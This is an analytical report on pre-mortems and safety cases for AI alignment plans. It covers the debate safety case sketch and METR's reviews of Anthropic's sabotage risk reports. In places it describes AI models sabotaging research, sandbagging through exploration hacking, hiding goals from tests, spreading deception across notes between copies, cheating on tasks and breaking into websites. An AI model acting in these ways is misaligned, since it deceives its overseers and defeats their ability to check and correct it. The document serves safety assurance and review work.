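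But the experiment used one scenario and, given the team sizes, only about 17 to 25 teams. *How to Catch a Black Swan* (Gallop, 2018), a dissertation on the same comparison, reports that the pre-mortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it wasn't superior on every measure. The scoring also rewarded originality, so a panel might have marked down a dull assumption even if a proposal depended on it, such as the premise in human feedback that raters can recognise bad outputs.

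In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held pre-mortems early in their own year-long game development projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Most of the reasons concerned how well the team would carry out the design, how its members would communicate, and whether the game was too complicated. Surprisingly few teams then revised their plans to make the game simpler, even though complexity was one of the main problems they had named.

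### One premise among many reasons

In most projects, a longer list of risks is useful because many moderate problems add up. But when a plan has moved its difficulty elsewhere, one false premise can defeat the safety argument even if the team deals with everything else on the list.

Suppose each reason has a 2 percent chance of naming that premise, independently of the others. A list of ten reasons then has an 18 percent chance of including it, and a list of thirteen has a 23 percent chance. That is a real improvement. But if the team has time to investigate only three reasons and picks them at random, the chance that one of the three names the premise is

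1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06.

The result is 6 percent for either list, so the extra reasons help only if the team can recognise which ones matter. The numbers are invented, and an experienced team would not choose at random, but debate's history shows that recognising the important reason can be harder than thinking of it. Debate's proposers already had ten worries in 2018, one of them close to the real problem, and thirty percent more reasons would have given them thirteen.

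This history also makes Klein's social explanation less relevant to published alignment research. Debate's proposers criticised their own idea, and Soares criticised more than a dozen approaches at once. Silence seems more likely inside a company about to deploy a model, where an engineer with doubts may be junior to the person who wants to launch it. If so, a pre-mortem would probably do more good there than in a forum thread.

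### A pre-mortem on the inspection plan

In a pre-mortem, the team pretends that a developer followed the inspection plan and deployed a model that passed. A year later, people discover that they have been acting on false answers from the model, with disastrous results. The team might write down the explanations below. It can sort them by asking whether the disaster would still have happened if everyone had carried out the plan perfectly.

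| Why did it fail? | Would it have failed anyway? | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior inspectors left, and their replacements misread the results | No | Execution failure |
| Engineers retrained the model after its inspection and deployed the new version unchecked | No | Execution failure |
| A manager overruled the inspectors to meet a launch date | No | Execution failure |
| The inspectors ran out of time and checked only a third of the network | Depends on why they ran out | Unclear |
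| The quantity labelled as the truth tracked what people would believe | Yes | False premise: inspectors can tell the two apart |
| The model honestly reported a belief that was wrong | Yes | False premise: an honest model is accurate enough to rely on |
| Copies of the model left notes for one another, and the deception was spread across the notes | Yes | False premise: deception shows up inside a single copy |

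The ledger for the same plan already listed the fifth answer but not the last two, so imagining a specific disaster added two premises to investigate.

The fourth answer needs a follow-up question about whether one more month would have been enough. If so, the failure was bad scheduling. But if a full inspection takes longer as models grow, no realistic schedule may be enough, and the plan has assumed that a full inspection is possible at all. The ledger treated the length of an inspection as a practical detail. A team that filed this answer under "scheduling" without asking further would miss that assumption.

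Klein's examples include both kinds of answer. At one company, a senior executive imagined that a research project had failed because there wasn't enough time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned this in a 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager fixed it by changing the schedule. The laptop problem was a false premise, because unless somebody changed the algorithm, the project would have been impractical however well the team carried it out.

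A real team would probably list more execution failures than this table does, as the game developers did. The leader could rule these out by changing the announcement: "We followed every step, on time and with excellent staff. Every inspection was done properly, and the model still deceived us. Why?" Nobody could then answer that an inspector had left or that a manager had ignored a warning. This is close to the breaker's second job in Demski's game, finding a case where every stated assumption holds and the outcome is still bad. But the participants look for the explanation they find most believable, while a breaker needs only a possible one. None of the experiments above tested this version.

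### Private exercises and missing records

None of this evidence involves an alignment proposal or an AI company's safety plan. The published accounts of debate, amplification, CCS and Redwood's classifier don't credit a pre-mortem with finding the assumption that caused trouble, so readers can't use them to compare what a team wrote in a pre-mortem with what later happened to its alignment plan.

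Teams also have reasons to keep the results private. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems on government strategies, worry that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They also worry that some participants could use the exercise to delay a plan or water it down in a futile effort to remove every risk. So they held their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". An AI company might well do the same, since a document that imagines its safety plan has failed would be awkward to explain to a regulator or a journalist.

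Privacy may make people more candid, but without a written record, even a successful pre-mortem can't be credited with finding a hidden assumption. A company could keep the discussion private and still store a dated list of the premises people raised, without their names. If the plan later failed, an outside reviewer could check whether the list included the premise that proved false.

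## How does splitting a safety case into claims reveal a missing premise?

A pre-mortem lists reasons a plan might fail, but it doesn't show which part of the plan's argument each reason would undermine. A safety case makes this easier to see because it sets out the whole argument and evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers introduced structured safety cases in the 1970s and developed ways to draw the argument as a diagram in the 1990s.

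In one of these notations, called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE), the diagram is a tree. The top claim is what the developer wants to show, for example that a system won't cause unacceptable harm. Sub-claims support it, sometimes in several layers, and evidence such as test results or a proof sits at the bottom. For each claim, the developer writes an argument explaining why the items directly below it are enough to support it. The argument might split the claim into parts, replace it with one that is easier to support, or explain why some evidence supports it.

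Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want nearly all the steps between claims to be deductive, meaning that a claim must be true if everything beneath it is true. Suppose engineers want to show that they tested a program properly. They claim that their procedure and their way of judging test results are sound, and that they tested the software they will install. The conclusion follows only if nothing else can spoil a test. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the engineers write that condition down as a side-claim, an extra premise that justifies the step, and find evidence for it too. Engineers who can't do so yet add a side-claim that reads "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

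A difficulty that a proposal has moved rather than solved tends to go unnoticed in the inferences between claims. These are easy to skip because they have no box of their own, whereas a reviewer will probably notice a boxed claim with no evidence under it. The SSH proofs failed in roughly this way, since their stated conditions could all hold while a real program leaked information.

Requiring deductive steps doesn't remove the difficulty, because a team can make any step valid by adding the side-claim "if the sub-claims are true, then the main claim is true". The side-claim may contain the whole original problem, but a reviewer can now see it and ask what supports it.

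Eliminative argumentation is a way of searching for such gaps. The team lists defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, and tries to remove each one with further argument or evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, shown here with examples from the software tests:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
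|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | The engineers tested last month's version |
| Undermining | A piece of evidence | Somebody edited the test log afterwards |
| Undercutting | The step between claims | All three sub-claims are true, but the tests left out the conditions in which people will use the program |

Undercutting defeaters are the most useful for finding missing premises. To look for an undercutting defeater, a reviewer accepts everything under a claim and tries to describe a case in which the claim is still false. This is the breaker's second job in Demski's game, applied to one step at a time instead of the whole plan.

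### The debate safety case

The most detailed example in alignment is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. It describes a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. Developers send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by inventing results.

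The sketch relies on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well is mostly honest, which here means that it gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To support the first claim, Buhl and colleagues need to show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. They split this into three sub-claims. The first is that debaters with realistic computing power can reach such an equilibrium, which the developer would have to prove mathematically. The second is that training has converged, which developers can check by seeing whether further training still helps. The third is that it has converged to the global equilibrium, and not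 just to a point that small changes can't improve.

There is little evidence for the last sub-claim. Algorithms can efficiently solve related games when all the strategies fit in a table, but debate has far too many strategies for that. Buhl and colleagues guess that the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some high-reward strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank. They want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward, but admit nobody knows how to get robust ones.

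People can't verify the second claim by checking the answers, because debate is meant to help with questions they can't answer themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore introduce an imaginary computation, *M*, which works through every possible argument and counterargument and queries a simulated human judge about each branch. *M* would take far too much computation to run. They then need two sub-claims: that debate gives roughly the same answers as *M*, and that *M*'s answers are mostly true.

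The first of these fails if obfuscated arguments can win, so the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent that. The second depends on several more claims. The tree of arguments has to lead to the truth, which it might not do if some truths can be known only through long experience, or if a debater uses a word in different senses on different branches. The judges have to be free of large systematic errors, which developers could partly test for with trial debates. *M* also has to be stable in the sense that prover-estimator debate requires. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to support this claim, and they leave its box blank as well. A side-claim is that *M* has no other problems, and the evidence for it would be that enough people had tried to find some.

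The third claim has no sub-claims. Its support is a plan to keep training the system through debate while it is in use. The developer would have to show that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the plan wouldn't work if a few errors could cause a catastrophe, because retraining would come too late.

For the fourth claim, they consider sabotaged papers, malicious code hidden in the datacentre's output, and the agent's escape, but work through only the first. They argue that effective sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one run given its error rate. Threat modelling would support the minimum of *Z*, and a calculation would support the claim that the agent can't reach it. They note that the agent might learn to do more damage with fewer actions, or mislead people over a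 long period with statements that are technically true.

The step from a low error rate to few bad actions in any single run needs a premise about how errors cluster. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But a model that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same error rate, and could sabotage one run in ten. Continued training would discourage this pattern only if the debates caught the errors. UK AISI makes the general point in its research agenda that learning theory usually treats failures as random, while the worst case for safety is a model that can choose when to fail.

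Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument in their safety case sketch isn't strong with current techniques. They present the sketch mainly as a way to identify the missing evidence.

### From empty boxes to research problems

UK AISI made this way of working the basis of its alignment agenda in 2025. Its team splits a proposal into a safety case sketch, leaves holes where evidence is missing, and tries to turn each hole into a problem that a specialist can work on without understanding the whole case. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, also emphasised that people can then work on the problems in parallel. The debate sketch produced five groups of problems:

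- improving debate protocols
- testing debate in practice
- preventing exploration hacking
- extending the argument to high-stakes settings
- working out how far honest answers lead to safe actions

According to the agenda, these problems weren't new, but the sketch made clear exactly what needs solving and what a solver may assume. This is weaker than finding an unknown premise, though a team member wrote in a discussion of the agenda that the exercise had made exploration hacking seem like a larger part of the problem than before.

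The institute has also used its map of problems to direct money. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that its Alignment Project was funding 60 research projects with a total of £27 million. The projects cover far more than debate, so the total doesn't show how much work went into any one gap.

By October 2026, researchers had made uneven progress on the gaps in the debate case. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) supplied the protocol that the sketch lacked for the obfuscation problem. A July 2026 revision reports that three new co-authors found and fixed an error in an earlier preprint's main theorem, caused by its definition of stability, so even a well-known premise had been wrong in its details.

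In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models to resist some kinds of training and used them to test possible countermeasures. Buhl and colleagues had asked for models like these, but studying them is still far from guaranteeing that a given model doesn't engage in exploration hacking.

The premise about human judges has been tested more directly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technical developments before and after they read a debate. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate, while hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. This is good evidence that debate can correct people, but 57.6 percent is not far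 above guessing, and *M* would need judges who are reliable on most questions.

AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results matter because the debate case would use AI models to simulate the human judges.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) looked for systematic errors. Each of 369 people read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by making them longer, adding jargon or including fallacies. This moved judgments towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. None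 of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect. But training would reward any technique that works on judges, so even a modest bias could grow.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes Google DeepMind's experiments with an AI judge on maths problems. In preliminary runs, the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate. The researchers then limited critiques to 150 words. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent under debate, 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when they trained on the correct answers. The result gives some support to the first two claims of the debate case, since training worked and the judge remained useful. But it required a rule designed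 for one particular bias, and developers might not know about other biases.

UK AISI has suggested a more general repair, which is to design the protocol on the assumption that people are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, rather than that their errors are random. If errors in the right places could reverse the answer, the protocol would mark it as uncertain. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds a theoretical result that a judge may need to inspect very little of a debate. This would make careful judging more practical, but it wouldn't reduce the judge's bias.

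In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed cases. This is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't show how many bad actions a more capable agent would need to cause harm.

Choosing honesty as the target is also a problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence people in other ways that nobody checked. Buhl and colleagues had already warned about a version of this problem, in which a paper's statements are true but misleading. The step from "the answers are correct" to "the system is safe" needs its own support, and the fifth group of research problems is partly about finding that support.

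### A safety case for the inspection plan

The developer in the inspection plan might want to claim that the deployed model answers questions honestly. A first attempt at a safety case, with two levels of claims below that one, could look like this:

| Claim | Sub-claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectors have correctly labelled what the model represents as true | The labels fit every scene that people understand; two teams of inspectors chose the same labels | Test results; the second team's report |
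| The model's answers match the labelled quantities | They match on a large sample of questions; the sample resembles what users will ask | Automated comparisons; usage records |
| The deployed model is the one that passed | Nobody changed the model after the inspection; the developer released no other version | File checks; release records |

Every sub-claim has some evidence, so the case looks complete. For each step, a reviewer can ask whether the claim on the left could be false even if everything on the right is true. The last row is fairly safe. In the second row, the sample might miss a rare type of question, but a larger sample would help.

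The first row has a much bigger gap, because a quantity that tracks human belief could pass both tests. The missing side-claim is that a quantity that tracks the truth where people can check it also does so where they can't. The safety case includes no evidence for this.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a useful way to see why more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. They say that evidence should do more than fit a claim, because it also has to distinguish the claim from its rivals. If *c* is the claim, *r* is a rival explanation and *e* is the evidence, one of the measures they discuss is

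[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | *r*)] ÷ [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | *r*)].

Suppose a correct label has a 95 percent chance of passing the tests, and a label chosen roughly at random has a 5 percent chance. If we score the evidence by the difference between these probabilities, passing scores 0.9 against the possibility that the label is random, which is strong support. But a label that tracks human belief also has a 95 percent chance of passing, so passing scores zero against that possibility. Testing ten thousand more scenes that people understand would not change this score, so the developer needs a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

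The assumption ledger contained the same premise, and the human simulator had already shown why it matters, so the example can't show that a team with no knowledge of human simulators would find the gap. But such a team can use the procedure to work out where to look and what to ask, and a reviewer who finds a gap can point to the exact step.

The step to the top claim also has a gap. All three claims in the left-hand column could be true of a model that misleads people by choosing which true things to mention. A developer could add a side-claim that users will ask about everything important, but few people would believe it.

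### Can a safety case hide a gap?

A tidy diagram can make a weak argument look strong. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about superficial arguments and about defeaters that a team includes mainly to raise confidence, presumably because they are easy to answer. To counter this, it recommends recording why the team included each defeater, how serious it is, what assumptions that judgment rests on and, if the team dismisses it, why. A reviewer can then check the dismissals, which are probably where a motivated team would make its worst mistakes.

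Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a second team write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. The second team has an easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater. This is a sensible response to authors' tendency to defend their own system, but in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby still said that the usefulness of countercases should be evaluated. UK AISI has also been cautious, saying that it isn't sure how much structure suits AI safety cases and that most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments.

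*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also criticizes alignment researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" but moving away from established practice. In other industries, engineers are supposed to use the case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers have tended to write theirs to justify deploying a system that already exists. The debate sketch partly answers this criticism, since it was written before the system existed and was used to decide what to research. But a sketch about a hypothetical system can't show whether a company would change a real one because of a gap in its safety case.

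Another objection is that the authors decide how to split each claim, so they can leave a difficulty out of every part. The usual reply is that they must add and support a side-claim that the list of parts is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend developing common arguments separately, such as a general theory of what makes a test sound, so that other experts can review them and later teams can reuse them. That works well when engineers already understand the subject. For alignment, nobody has a complete list of the ways training can go wrong, so the side-claim lets reviewers see the authors' choice but doesn't make it correct.

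One method scores a safety case by counting how many of the listed defeaters the team has resolved, so a case with three out of four resolved gets 3|4. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that some researchers have criticised this measure. It is easy to inflate. If the team adds 15 trivial defeaters and resolves them all, the score becomes 18|19, but the unresolved defeater may still be fatal.

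Probabilities have problems too. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from every one by slightly changing the proposals' own examples. Practitioners also seem unenthusiastic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom expressed a positive opinion of numerical methods.

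Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a team should first make sure the argument is sound and only then estimate confidence, using simple rules such as adding up the doubts. If a team has 1 percent doubt about each of three sub-claims and 20 percent doubt about the side-claim that connects them, its doubt about the main claim is at most 23 percent. Without the side-claim, the team would have calculated 3 percent.

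The 20 percent is still a guess, and Bloomfield and Rushby treat such totals as useful mainly for comparison, but a team can use them to decide what to work on. Halving its doubt about all three sub-claims would lower the total from 23 to 21.5 percent, while halving its doubt about the side-claim would lower it to 13 percent.

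## What have reviewers of real safety cases caught and missed?

The safety case for the inspection plan is short enough that a careful reader can find its main gap in a few minutes. Reviewers of real cases may have to read hundreds of pages and don't know how many gaps to expect. Engineers in older industries have reviewed safety cases for decades, and outside reviewers of AI developers' safety arguments have published several detailed results since 2025.

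### Two readers, different flaws

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, collected eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. The first was for a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, the second was a preliminary case for the safety of European airspace as a whole, and the third was a case that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for ten million years. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked any reasoning that looked faulty, then agreed on a final list.

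| Safety case | Flaws marked by reader A | Flaws marked by reader B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Radioactive waste | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only eight of the 45 flaws on the final lists came from both readers. Part of the difference arose because, in the first case, reader A marked a repeated mistake a few times and then ignored it, while reader B marked it every time. In the same case, each reader also found two ambiguous passages, with no overlap. Reader A, who had more training in logic, found a greater variety of flaws.

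The most common problem in the first case was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For example, the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid rested on four premises, but three stated only that parts of the training had been specified. Both readers noticed that the whole-airspace case lacked a premise about what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next region. Every region could therefore follow its rules while the airspace as a whole was unsafe.

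The overlap between the readers also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. In the whole-airspace case, reader A found four of the eight flaws that reader B found. If A also found about half of all the flaws, A's ten imply a total of about 20. The two readers found 14 between them, so about six would be on neither list. The true number could easily be higher, because some flaws are harder for everyone to see.

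Greenwell and colleagues judged the reasoning, not the safety of the systems, so some of these flaws may have been harmless. They planned controlled trials to see whether their list of 33 common fallacies would help students and engineers recognise bad arguments. Even a successful trial wouldn't show whether safety cases prevent accidents, and clear evidence on that is hard to find. Industries often adopt safety cases alongside other reforms after a disaster, so a later fall in accidents doesn't show which reform worked.

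### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

An accident investigation can at least show what one safety case missed. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

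The Nimrod already had a safety case. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the aerospace company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote it, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes findings that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The work ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire.

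The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case missed a fire risk from a duct that contained a hot pipe, and another from a modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. In passages reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified both risks and prevented the accident.

The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. People who already accept a safety case's top claim have little reason to look for situations in which it is false.

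A long safe record is weak evidence against a rare hazard. Suppose a fleet has a 2 percent chance each year of a fatal fire from one badly placed pipe. The chance of 30 years without such a fire is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the record barely distinguishes a safe fleet from one with this hazard. An engineer would have learned much more by asking where leaking fuel could go.

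The independent adviser didn't prevent any of this, so bringing in an outsider is not enough. The government rejected four of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014). One of the four was to rename safety cases "risk cases". The term "safety case" slightly encourages writers to conclude that the system is safe.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own documents of this kind "risk reports". In October 2025 it published a pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible obligations under its safety policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. They defined sabotage as misaligned autonomous action that contributes significantly to a later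 catastrophe.

They went through nine ways sabotage could happen and made three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR reviewed the pilot. The Stress-Testing team, represented by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, is an internal group that challenges the company's safety arguments. METR is an independent nonprofit that tests AI models. Both groups saw the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that both accepted the conclusion but raised concerns about some of the arguments and evidence.

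For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received the stress-testing team's draft review, samples of data from Anthropic's alignment tests and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. It could also send written questions and speak to key employees, but it couldn't directly verify some of the answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. METR asked to interview staff who hadn't seen Anthropic's written answers, but spoke to only one before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the written answers.

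METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. It resembles an assumption ledger, except that the reviewer writes the premises and the developer has to confirm or deny each one. For example, METR asked whether training had directly penalised the model for writing down misaligned reasoning. The answer mattered because Anthropic used the model's written reasoning as evidence about its goals, and that evidence is weaker if training has shaped what the model writes.

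Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its argument. This is the clearest example in the 2025 review of someone finding a false premise. METR did it with a follow-up question, and the relevant facts were already inside the company.

METR agreed with the first general claim and mostly agreed with the other two. It thought the second claim covered complex tasks reasonably well, but that Anthropic had applied it too broadly by including simple ones. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of the issues in the draft, though some of those in the published version were new.

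METR objected to one argument that resembles the flight-training mistake. Anthropic had cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 as a reason to think it couldn't carry out complicated plans, and METR replied that the two had little to do with each other. METR also questioned tests in which auditors had found hidden misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It thought those behaviours were so common and strange that finding them was little evidence that auditors could find subtle or rare ones. It also asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what result would change the conclusion.

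### Claude Opus 4.6

METR began its next review on 11 February 2026, after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version it received that day. The safety argument now had eight pathways and four general claims. METR again saw the unredacted text and the stress-testing team's draft, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. After reading METR's comments, Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR reviewed separately.

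| Anthropic's claim | METR on the February version | METR on the March version |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Agree, with significant issues | Agree, with significant issues |

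Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would most plausibly come from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model is trained by reward. METR objected to "the implicit claim that non-RL sources of misalignment can be ignored", since earlier stages of training could also produce such goals. Anthropic revised the argument, and METR withdrew the objection. METR also withdrew one other significant issue and six minor ones.

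A second premise was still missing in March. Anthropic had listed the claims that would determine whether its assessment also applied to future models. The 2025 pilot's list included the claim that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The 2026 list omitted this claim, although the argument about sabotage inside other companies depended heavily on it. METR found the omission by comparing the two lists, which is a good reason for a developer to keep a single list and record why it removes a claim.

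The third claim remained uncertain mainly because METR suspected that the model could sometimes tell when it was being tested. Anthropic replied that it generated fresh test scenarios each time, but METR wanted direct measurements of how often the model recognised a test and whether this changed its behaviour. While measuring the length of tasks the model could complete, METR also found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor. It had used different procedures for the two models, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but the cheating suggested that Anthropic's tests could miss other misbehaviour.

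Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its experiments had methodological problems and probably overstated a worrying ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but it also made METR think it slightly more likely that the other experiments had undetected problems.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, partly for a reason outside the safety argument. In its summary, METR says it would have been less confident if people hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are useful evidence against frequent and obvious failures. But the same kind of evidence reassured people about the Nimrod, and nobody could have had it before the release.

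### Sixteen answers

METR was more critical of another argument about Opus 4.6. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic used to measure this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of them thought it could.

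METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey. Five people first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant. Four then changed their answers. The fifth had apparently answered a different question and never answered this one directly, but METR found that Anthropic had counted that person as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

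The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same result as 16 who put it at 1 percent. The survey could therefore support a conclusion of "probably not yet", but not the "very unlikely" that Anthropic needed.

METR also questioned two premises that a better survey wouldn't have fixed:

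- Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, so if the model couldn't automate AI research, it supposedly couldn't automate dangerous research elsewhere. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.
- Anthropic considered only full automation. METR replied that AI progress could speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

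METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion, and again relied on outside evidence. It had its own test results, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. That is the most useful finding, and a reader who looked only at the verdict would miss it.

### What nobody had asked the reviewers to check

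Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026, disclosed a gap in its safeguards that had existed at the time of the February report. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off the filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons, along with the filters' logs, in a system that contractors used to give feedback on models. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, had people check 62 that looked risky, and found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help.

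The gap in filter coverage lasted eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February report had left the contractor system out of its scope, and METR hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. The unexamined premise was that every conversation passed through the filters. Better tests of the filters would not have revealed the gap, because the filters could work perfectly on every conversation they received.

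Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, and in three incidents broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that it could say more convincingly that it had found none. Greenwell and colleagues likewise note in their list of fallacies that a lack of evidence against a claim supports it only after a thorough search.

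These discoveries show why a reviewer should ask what an argument leaves out before checking the evidence for its claims. They don't show that METR was wrong about Opus 4.6.

Reviewers can also disagree about whether the list of dangers is complete. In both sabotage reviews, METR accepted that low risk on each listed pathway implied low risk overall. In August 2026 Anthropic stated a similar premise as a separate claim, that its threat modelling was sufficient, and Zvi rejected it. He argued that having prepared answers to eight anticipated dangers is little evidence about a danger nobody anticipated. He also objected that Anthropic concentrated on intentional harm, when recent incidents at OpenAI had mostly involved AI systems causing damage while pursuing other goals.

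Zvi didn't have METR's access and found several claims hard to judge from outside. But he could question this premise without confidential data, and Anthropic had made that easier by writing the premise down.

### Were the reviews in time?

None of METR's findings counts as a catch in the strict sense, because Anthropic had already deployed the models. The reviews could still affect later models, and Anthropic did revise its arguments. But the delay is long for a company that replaces its models every few months. When METR published its review of the research-automation argument on 8 May 2026, it noted that it didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of that model since 24 February.

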